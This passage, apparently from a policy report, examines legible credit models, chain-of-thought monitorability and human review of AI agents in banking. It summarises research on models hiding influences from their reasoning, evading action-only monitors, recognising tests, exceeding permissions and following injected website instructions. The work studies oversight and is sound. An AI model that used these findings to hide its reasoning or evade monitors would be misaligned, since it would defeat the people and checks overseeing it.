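In a second test, the regulator cared only about performance in a bad economy. The audited complex model again beat the simple model with the regulator's weights, in good times and bad. But the lender would have done better with a simple model that used the lender's weights. Averaged over good and bad times as the lender weights them, the error would be 0.123 with that model and 0.131 with the audited complex one. So whether both sides gain from replacing a ban with an audit depends on who sets the simple model's weights under the ban.

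Rudin could also object that a five-variable regression represents interpretable models poorly, since it is always possible to create a trade-off by removing parts of a good model. Zhao and Cochran's scorecards, or a hand-computed risk score, would be a harder test.

The theoretical result depends on several assumptions:

- The lender and the regulator both judge predictions by their squared distance from an ideal. A real lender cares about profit, which depends heavily on applicants near the cutoff for approval.
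- The simplified description is a linear regression on a few variables, and the regulator can enforce the weights she chooses.
- The lender can choose any function, including all the simple ones, and has enough data to estimate it well.
- The regulator knows as much as the lender about how applicants' files relate to repayment.

The last assumption is demanding, because a regulator with the knowledge to work out which weights she wants could almost build the model herself. The theory also treats explanation only as a tool for supervision. A refused applicant learns nothing from a regulator's audit, so the audit can't replace a duty to give the applicant reasons.

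### Did lenders hold back?

Bankers have often said that legibility requirements kept them from using promising models. Risk.net's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports fears that a request for information from American regulators would stifle such models when they are hard to explain. According to WatersTechnology's *Show your workings*, trouble explaining models to regulators and senior managers held back machine learning in most banks' core lending business. Blattner, Stark and colleagues write that many lenders hesitated to adopt such models, or adopted them in forms that gave up much of their value. Banks have a reason to say this, since it supports lighter rules. Senior managers might also reject a model they can't follow even if no regulator asked about it.

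There is less evidence about what lenders did. FinRegLab, whose framework draws on discussions with large banks, reports that banks adopted machine learning more slowly for underwriting than for uses such as fraud detection, for regulatory and technical reasons. Some lenders have policies that severely limit the complexity of their models. Banks also tend to use fewer variables than other lenders, some of which use thousands.

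Banks build simpler models than other lenders do, but both must give refused applicants reasons, so that duty alone can't explain the difference. Guidance on model risk might explain it, since the guidance applies only to banks. But banks also say that extra variables cost money to maintain and can make a model fit its training data too closely, and they would have those concerns without any guidance.

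The duty to give reasons is a likelier explanation than the guidance on model risk for why adoption was slower in underwriting than in fraud detection, because the guidance covered both. Faster feedback on fraud could also explain the difference. A bank often learns about a fraud within weeks but may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults, so it can correct a bad fraud model sooner.

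These patterns fit a mild architecture effect, in which lenders adopt machine learning but restrict it. Better evidence would come from records of accurate models that lenders built and tested but rejected because they couldn't explain them. Lenders seldom publish such records.

### From credit scores to agents

Rudin's argument is hard to apply to agents because it depends on structured data. The agent that handles disputed payments reads letters and decides which records to look up, and a scorecard can do neither. The simpler alternative is a fixed workflow, but the credit studies provide no estimate of how much accuracy a workflow would lose. They are more relevant where part of the agent's work is to estimate a number, such as the probability that a transfer is fraudulent. A readable score might do nearly as well there as an opaque one.

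Explanations of an agent's decisions are also harder to reuse. A scorecard is one function, so anyone who learns its weights can explain every decision it produces. An agent given the same claim twice may open different records each time, so an explanation of one run may not apply to the next. As with the refused loan applicant, repeated runs would show only how the agent tends to decide.

The idea of a targeted audit carries over better. A bank saves money when its agent wrongly denies a claim, so the bank's interests and the regulator's diverge most over denials. If the agent denies 5% of claims and an examiner has time to read 200 files, a random sample will contain only about ten denials. She would learn more about whether the agent wrongly denies claims by reading 200 denials.

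But she couldn't rely on the theorem for the files she didn't read. In the theory, the lender fills in the unseen part of the model with the most accurate predictions it can make, and the model doesn't change after the audit. A bank, however, may change its agent the following month, and an agent's unseen work includes actions, such as opening another customer's account, as well as predictions.

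## What it costs to keep an agent's reasoning readable

Unlike a scorecard, an agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. A bank that could rely on this text might keep a highly capable model and still see why the model denied a claim. Since 2025, developers have begun to measure how much the text reveals and what they give up to keep it informative.

### Why written reasoning is useful but incomplete

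*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons a model's chain of thought might expose misbehaviour. The model sometimes has to write out its reasoning to finish a task, and it may tend to do so even when it doesn't have to.

Agents need to write out long reasoning because of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each word by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the bottom only as words, which the model then reads. If a problem takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and the stack can perform 60 in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results at least four times.

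The text still leaves out much of the computation inside the model's layers, and it might cover only the harmless part of the reasoning. A model could also come to use words in ways that people can't decode, though its early training on human writing makes this less likely.

A monitor can be useful without a full account of an agent's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues report that models often openly state what they are doing wrong, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If a payment agent wrote that, a bank could stop the transfer even if the agent had left out much of its other reasoning. But a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on easy tasks where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. The reasons a model states also may not be its true ones.

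### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan and colleagues that set out the most widely used tests. OpenAI defines monitorability much as section 1 does, as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. The property can be misconduct or something innocent, such as whether the agent relied on a particular hint.

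The metric, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) states it, is a simple product:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a bank has 1,000 denied claims, and in 100 of them the agent ignored evidence that favoured the customer. A monitor flags 80 of those 100 and passes 810 of the other 900. Its score is the share of bad files it flags times the share of good files it passes, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that passed every file would be right 90% of the time but would score 0 × 1 = 0. One that flipped a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the highest score for random flagging, because flagging a share r of the files gives r(1 − r), which peaks at r = 0.5.

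The score doesn't reflect how common the problem is, which matters a lot to whoever pays for the reviews. If the agent ignored evidence in only 100 of 100,000 files, the same monitor would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others. At five minutes per flagged file, reviewers would spend about 840 hours to find 80 bad denials. Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms matter less if the agent can easily try again.

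### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, in three groups. The bank examples are illustrations.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | A similar test at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the agent's surroundings and see whether a monitor can tell that this changed its behaviour | Add a note saying that a manager doubts the customer, and look for the note's influence in the reasoning |
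| Process | Use problems with few valid solutions and see whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took | Ask which of two permitted methods the agent used to calculate a refund |
| Outcome-property | Use tasks where the output reliably shows a property, such as cheating, and see whether a monitor can predict it | Ask whether the agent closed a claim by marking a check complete that it never ran |

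Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and they gained more from extra computing time. OpenAI found most leading models "fairly monitorable", and more so when they reasoned for longer. But the results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to please the user. That would matter to a bank whose agent deals with insistent customers.

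OpenAI warns that the tests may lack realism, that models may detect that they are being tested, and that many properties remain untested. The test designs also have weaknesses. An intervention test works only on questions where the change affects the model's answer often enough to measure. Researchers have to discard the rest, and because the remaining questions differ for each model, two models' scores may come from different questions. In a process test, a model might find a valid solution that the experts didn't list, and the monitor would lose marks for failing to recognize it.

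The outcome-property tests are closest to what a bank needs, but they depend on labelling misconduct correctly. For some coding tasks, OpenAI sets a limit on program length that is meant to be too short for any honest solution, and counts a model that meets it as having cheated. A strong model can sometimes write an honest program that short, which is then wrongly labelled as cheating.

Monitorability is also hard to measure when a model behaves well. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses OpenAI's public tests to compare DiffusionGemma, which drafts text in blocks, with Gemma, a more conventional model. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only outcome-property dataset that OpenAI had released, so a monitor had nothing to detect. On the other tests, it was about as monitorable as Gemma, even though it wrote less.

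### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also trained models of different sizes. The largest used about a hundred times as much computation as the smallest in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. OpenAI then gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before it answers. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. The larger model was probably harder to monitor because it does more computation for each word and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

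OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of choosing the smaller model. One is the extra computation the smaller model needs to match the larger one. The other is the capability the user gives up by not spending that computation on the larger model. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small but gives no percentage in its summary. The invented figures below show why the distinction matters.

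| Per hardship claim | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort | Large model, higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word fragments written | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Cost of computation | $0.10 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Time | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Monitorability score | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Compared with the large model at low effort, the small one costs the bank six cents more and takes 30 seconds longer. The bank could instead spend 16 cents to run the large model at higher effort and get two more decisions right in every hundred. In the earlier example of hardship claims, reviewers caught half of the agent's errors. A missed error cost $600 and a caught one cost $60 to redo, so the average error cost $330. Two points of accuracy are then worth $6.60 a claim, about a hundred times the extra cost of computation.

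The bank could recover that loss if the small model's reasoning helped reviewers catch about 62% of that model's errors, compared with the 50% they catch of the large model's. So even a small loss of capability can outweigh the computing bill, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much better people review when they can read the reasoning.

Delay matters less in this example. A customer who waits ten days for a decision won't notice another 30 seconds, though a shopper whose card payment is on hold would. OpenAI did not account for waiting time. It also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not follow the trend, so the tax could be quite different for another family of models or for work outside maths, science and coding.

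### Two earlier measurements

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar trade-off between accuracy and legibility. They trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker model learned to look for subtle mistakes. People given little time to check the solutions judged them more accurately as training went on. A model trained only to get the right answer was more accurate, but its solutions were harder to check.

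That experiment examined the solution a model presents to its reader. At a bank, this would be closer to the letter explaining a denial than to the agent's private reasoning. The only downside was reduced capability, because the developer had to train the model toward a second goal.

A year later, models' private reasoning seemed to be readable without any trade-off. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade five models' reasoning on hard problems, using their legibility and coverage scales from section 1. Average scores ran from 97% to almost 100% for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. The faults were mostly minor. Some reasoning went in circles, DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and one model sometimes gave an answer that its reasoning never mentioned.

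The researchers checked the grader by scrambling some of the texts and deleting steps from others, and the scores fell as they should. But they graded only correct answers to problems chosen to be hard enough that the models had to write their reasoning down. The scores are therefore weak evidence about routine work, which includes most of what a bank would give an agent. They would also stop being a good guide if models no longer needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems.

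### Newer models write less down

That began to happen during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release. The paper found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

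The clearest change is that models can do more without writing. AISI rated maths problems by how long a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's report by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, earlier models could solve problems of up to about six minutes without written working, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed about forty. A disputes analyst might need less than forty minutes for a routine claim. Minutes of maths don't translate directly into minutes of reading bank records, but such a model could plausibly settle a simple dispute and leave only its tool calls as evidence.

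Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models more often went undetected by monitors that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

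In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. The researchers acknowledge that both are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. Performance without a chain of thought improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining).

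Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining, so its link to less monitorable reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants both capability and readable reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of this link and urges all leading developers to publish how perplexity and monitorability change together.

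Architecture is easier for a developer to choose. According to press reports that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its work through the same layers several times before producing a word. In the earlier illustration, three passes through 60 layers would allow 180 steps, so the model could solve the 300-step problem after writing once instead of four times. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that such designs, and agents that exchange internal numbers instead of words, could very quickly make monitoring much harder. It asks companies to share evidence on how much monitorability they give up for performance.

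The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it. It also helped with models that hadn't been degraded. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. However, a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might learn to add text that predicts its answer well but plays little part in reaching it.

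If the method works on the largest models, a developer would need to do some additional training to keep reasoning readable. If it doesn't, the developer might have to forgo a better base model or architecture, and the main sacrifice would be capability.

### What a buyer would give up

A company could try to avoid the problem by staying with an older model. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is significantly harder to monitor, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a model that performs better but may be harder to follow. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives some idea of what the older GPT-5.6 Sol would cost a buyer.

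On a test of ordinary computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A buyer who chose Sol for its more readable reasoning would give up about seven points and wait nearly twice as long. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of readable reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways, and some of Astra's gains may be unrelated to how much it writes.

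The older model also behaved worse in one respect. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A risk officer could reasonably prefer Astra for this reason, even though she can't read its reasoning. But she would be relying on a test, and models sometimes recognize tests. AISI found that one recent model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, which researchers knew largely because its reasoning was still readable.

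### Who can choose

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the developer who trains a model is generally not the company that deploys it. The developer chooses the architecture and training, and decides how much of the reasoning customers can see. A bank, for example, can choose only among the models and effort levels on offer. It pays for the extra computation and the reviewers' time, and it has to accept the delay.

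Even researchers at leading laboratories have trouble seeing the reasoning of other companies' models. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded the internal text rather than the summaries users see, so they could use only two of Google's own models and three whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI compared its models with three outside models that gave access to the full chain of thought. Two were downloadable, and the third was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released ten months earlier. An ordinary bank is unlikely to get better access than these laboratories had.

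| What the vendor shows | What the bank can do |
|---|---|
| The full reasoning | Run its own monitor, keep the text on file and compare models by how much they reveal |
| A summary | Read an edited account, and depend on the vendor to monitor the original |
| Nothing | Monitor the agent's actions, and depend on the vendor for the rest |

A summary can omit what a reviewer needs. The payment agent might write in its reasoning that it is skipping the login records because the deadline is close, while the summary mentions only that it reviewed the account and the payee. The bank could ask the agent afterwards whether it had skipped anything, but OpenAI's experiments suggest that this has limited value. Follow-up questions helped monitors a good deal when they could read the reasoning behind the agent's new answer, and less when they saw only the answer. OpenAI concluded that models are not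 forthcoming with users but reveal more in their reasoning.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to withhold an agent's reasoning, besides keeping competitors from copying it. Korbak and colleagues worry that if customers could read all of it, developers would feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe and to avoid legal or reputational trouble. It would then be less useful to every monitor, including the vendor's own. The researchers make no recommendation about whether to show it. If a bank uses an agent, the agent's reasoning may therefore stay most informative when the bank can't read it.

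A bank might instead ask the vendor to run monitors on the full text and report the findings, or to publish test results. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability scores with each model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote that request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, including an evaluation by AISI. A buyer can use such results to compare models, but the customer's file would still lack the reasons for a particular denial.

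The laws and guidance in sections 2 and 3 seldom require those private reasons, so most banks can currently ignore the tax. A rule that did require an agent's full reasoning on file would limit a bank to models whose vendors disclose it. Suppose the best of these models decides 88% of hardship claims correctly, and the best model with hidden reasoning decides 92%. At $330 an error, the rule would cost the bank $13.20 a claim, far more than the six cents of extra computation in the earlier example. This cost would also be an architecture effect created by the vendors' disclosure policies, and the bank would face it even if the better model's developer could read its reasoning perfectly.

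## Whether a readable record gives real oversight

An organization that requires readable records expects its reviewers to catch more mistakes. In the earlier example, catching more mistakes could make the open-ended agent worth using for hardship claims again. But reviewers might still miss mistakes if the record doesn't show what drove the agent's decision, if they read it badly, or if the agent has learned to write whatever satisfies them.

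### Do models state what influenced them?

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they usually plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

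Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. That rate varied with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear link to model size.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
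|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

If the same pattern holds at a bank, an agent would be more likely to disclose that it used leaked information than that it deferred to a manager who doubted the customer.

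The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same texts raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, leaving the model nothing to disclose. To find out how truthful its agent's reasoning is, a bank would have to test the agent on the kind of files the bank handles.

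A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. A bank whose vendor hides the reasoning would see only the answers.

The emails and records that agents retrieve with tools also influence their decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) compared how often the reasoning of 15 models mentioned cues from different sources. In 12 of them, the reasoning was more likely to mention a cue implied in the user's message than one stated explicitly in a tool's output. This is a concern for the payment agent, which gets most of its information through tools.

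Stated reasoning can be untrue even when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports cases where the reasoning gave no false reasons but left out important parts of the decision.

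A reviewer who judges an agent by its reasoning may also reject good decisions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems with written steps that a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. A reviewer who required valid steps would have rejected these answers, even though the models may have reasoned well internally.

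The reverse problem is easier to catch. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated, but that those decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. A careful reader could notice, for example, that the file supports a refund but the agent denied it.

Written reasoning seems to be better evidence of misconduct than of ordinary reasons. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. But models that Chen and colleagues trained with rewards for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A lender therefore can't safely copy its reasons for refusing a loan from its agent's reasoning.

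### What people do with a clear explanation

Even a completely truthful record helps only if people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

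People who saw a formula with two variables were better at guessing what the model would predict, so the formula made the model easier to understand. But they didn't follow the model's good predictions any more closely. Participants also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

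In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The most likely explanation is that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The participants were members of the public using a very simple model, so trained analysts might do better. A bank could still easily adopt both remedies by having analysts record their own view of a claim first and by flagging unusual claims.

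An agent's reasoning is much longer than a formula with two variables. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in such reasoning found it repetitive and hard to follow, especially where the model corrected itself partway through. Some checked the facts with a web search or their own knowledge instead of following the argument.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people noticed errors in a model's reasoning. Those who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more found fewer errors. Trust may have made them careless, or they may have kept trusting the model because they missed the errors. People were also poor at noticing omissions. In the disputed payment, the agent's most serious fault might be that it never opened the login records, which wouldn't make any sentence in its reasoning wrong.

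### Approval by habit

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code written by AI agents, found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which fits habit better than it fits improvement in the agents. Approval rates don't measure whether more bad code got through, so the paper suggests showing reviewers their rates alongside data on later defects.

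The number of approval requests matters too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. At one minute each, 500 requests take more than eight hours. By the 300th, the reviewer is likely to be clicking "approve" without reading, so the system that requires more approvals may let more harm through.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 105 of them, the user's review contributed to the problem. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, it might show a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. The reports can't show how often prompts prevented damage, because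 people rarely report damage that was avoided.

A rule that someone must approve every step can weaken the review of each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes comments to the US government in which Microsoft argued for sending people only the uncertain or high-impact actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also notes that attackers could flood reviewers with requests.

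An organization can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in an agent's output, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the rough estimate is 70%. It will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

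### Green's argument against oversight policies

If people oversee algorithms this badly, laws that rely on them might do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and makes an argument with roughly these steps:

1. People can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't improve much when they get explanations.
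2. The promise of human oversight nevertheless reassures legislators and the public, so governments adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected.
3. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision, although agency leaders and vendors chose the system.

Green's main example is COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest. Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. Yet American judges often depart from such tools to detain people the tools would release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

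This argument predicts the opposite effect on which tasks organizations automate. If a quick signature satisfies the law, a legibility requirement adds little cost, catches few errors and makes it respectable to automate work that nobody can check well. This could happen at a company that assigns an overseer to its hiring agent under the EU's AI Act.

The second step is the hardest to establish, because it depends on governments rejecting or improving an algorithm if they couldn't promise oversight, and some might have used it anyway. Most of Green's evidence also concerns people who see a score or a recommendation, and a good record of an agent's work would give them more to check. Green would still let agencies rely on oversight, but an agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and then get public approval before using the algorithm. Testing whether reviewers catch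 planted errors could provide some of that evidence.

### Reviews that worked

Human review has sometimes caught many errors. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. In a study by Kirchner and colleagues, people also did better at checking maths solutions as the solutions became more legible.

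Security experts have also reviewed AI findings on a large scale. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Experts, mostly from independent firms, assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. Their review spared software maintainers from spending time on 165 false or doubtful reports, but 4,450 reports were still waiting for review. Fixing flaws takes even longer. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of patches for 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

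The security experts could try a reported flaw on the software, and the readers of maths solutions could redo a line of algebra. A readable record probably helps most when it directs a reviewer to something she can test herself in this way. For example, an analyst can check "the payee's shop is two miles from her home" on a map, but "the claim seems inconsistent" gives her nothing to check.

### Records written to satisfy the reader

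If an organization rewards agents for records that look good, it may get better records without better work. Suppose a bank compares two versions of its payment agent by having analysts skim the files each version produces. The analysts approve 95% of tidy files when the decision is right and 85% when it's wrong. For untidy files, the rates are 70% and 50%.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
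| Decisions that are right | 90% | 84% |
| Files that are tidy | 50% | 100% |
| Files the analysts approve | 81% | 93% |
| Wrong decisions approved, per 1,000 files | 68 | 136 |

The bank would choose version B, even though it makes more mistakes and twice as many of them get past the analysts. The analysts respond to whether a decision is right, but they respond more to tidiness.

Training can have the same effect inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that developers reward models for giving reasons that people find acceptable, so models become good at producing them, whatever happened inside the model. Korbak and colleagues point out that even when developers don't grade the reasoning, training a model's final answers to look good can also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Even using a monitor only to find and fix flaws in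 the training tasks may, over many rounds, favour models whose misconduct the monitor misses.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to source documents. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet argued in 65% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation before it produced an unfaithful output. A monitor that saw only the reasoning would find it responsible, and would need the original instruction to see that the model had done a different task. A bank should therefore store the agent's instructions with its reasoning. Otherwise, if an agent told to summarize a customer's evidence left out a statement it found implausible and gave a sensible explanation, a reviewer could miss that it hadn't followed its instructions.

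Rewarding legibility doesn't always produce records that are convincing but wrong. Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known answers and a checker trained on convincing wrong solutions, so good presentation alone received less reward. A bank could similarly score its agent's files only on old claims where it later learned the truth. Staff also write case notes with an auditor in mind, so the agent's files should be compared with those notes rather than with a perfect record.

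### Checks that don't need a readable process

An organization can also control an agent without following its steps. Each method has gaps, as the disputed payment shows.

| Check | In the disputed payment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | Run the agent on old claims where the bank knows the truth | Kinds of claims where the truth never came out |
| Sampling with expert review | Have a specialist reinvestigate 300 closed claims from the beginning | Errors in the claims she didn't draw |
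| Limits on permissions | Block refunds above $500 and access to other customers' accounts | Bad decisions within the limits |
| Reversible actions | Credit the account provisionally while the claim is open | Harm that nobody notices, or that nobody can undo |
| Machine-checked proof | Prove that the refund software can't pay more than the disputed amount | Whether the customer made the transfer |

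Outcome tests find only the failures that someone thought to look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that when software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For instance, a program can refund the same claim twice without triggering any of them.

The number of cases a reviewer needs to sample hardly depends on how many the agent handles. If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision, whether the agent made ten thousand decisions or ten million. A specialist who recognizes only half of the errors she sees needs about 600 to have the same chance of catching one. Sampling takes much less work than reviewing every case, but it only estimates the error rate and doesn't protect most of the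 customers affected by errors.

Limits on permissions work even if nobody is paying attention. The Singapore report describes three levels of restriction in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Approval fatigue can weaken the first two levels, but not the third. Agents can have more freedom when their actions are reversible, since a bank can take back a provisional credit but not a letter that revealed another customer's history.

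### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of a result that people can trust without being able to read how it was produced. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

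The project started with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. The researchers turned the property each test checked into a precise mathematical statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote proofs that each statement held for every input under 64 megabytes. The core of the Rocq proof checker then checked each proof.

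*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Someone who read one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read them all, but nobody has to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify. Finished proofs were already easy to check, and AI has made them easier to write, so this kind of check is now practical for much more software.

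The guarantee is narrow, however. It covers 239 specified starting points in the libraries and assumes each program runs in a single thread on a simplified model of one type of processor and of Linux. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the proofs don't cover problems caused by multiple threads, code that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. Claude also fixed bugs in the programs, and proofs about the repaired versions don't protect people who still run the old ones.

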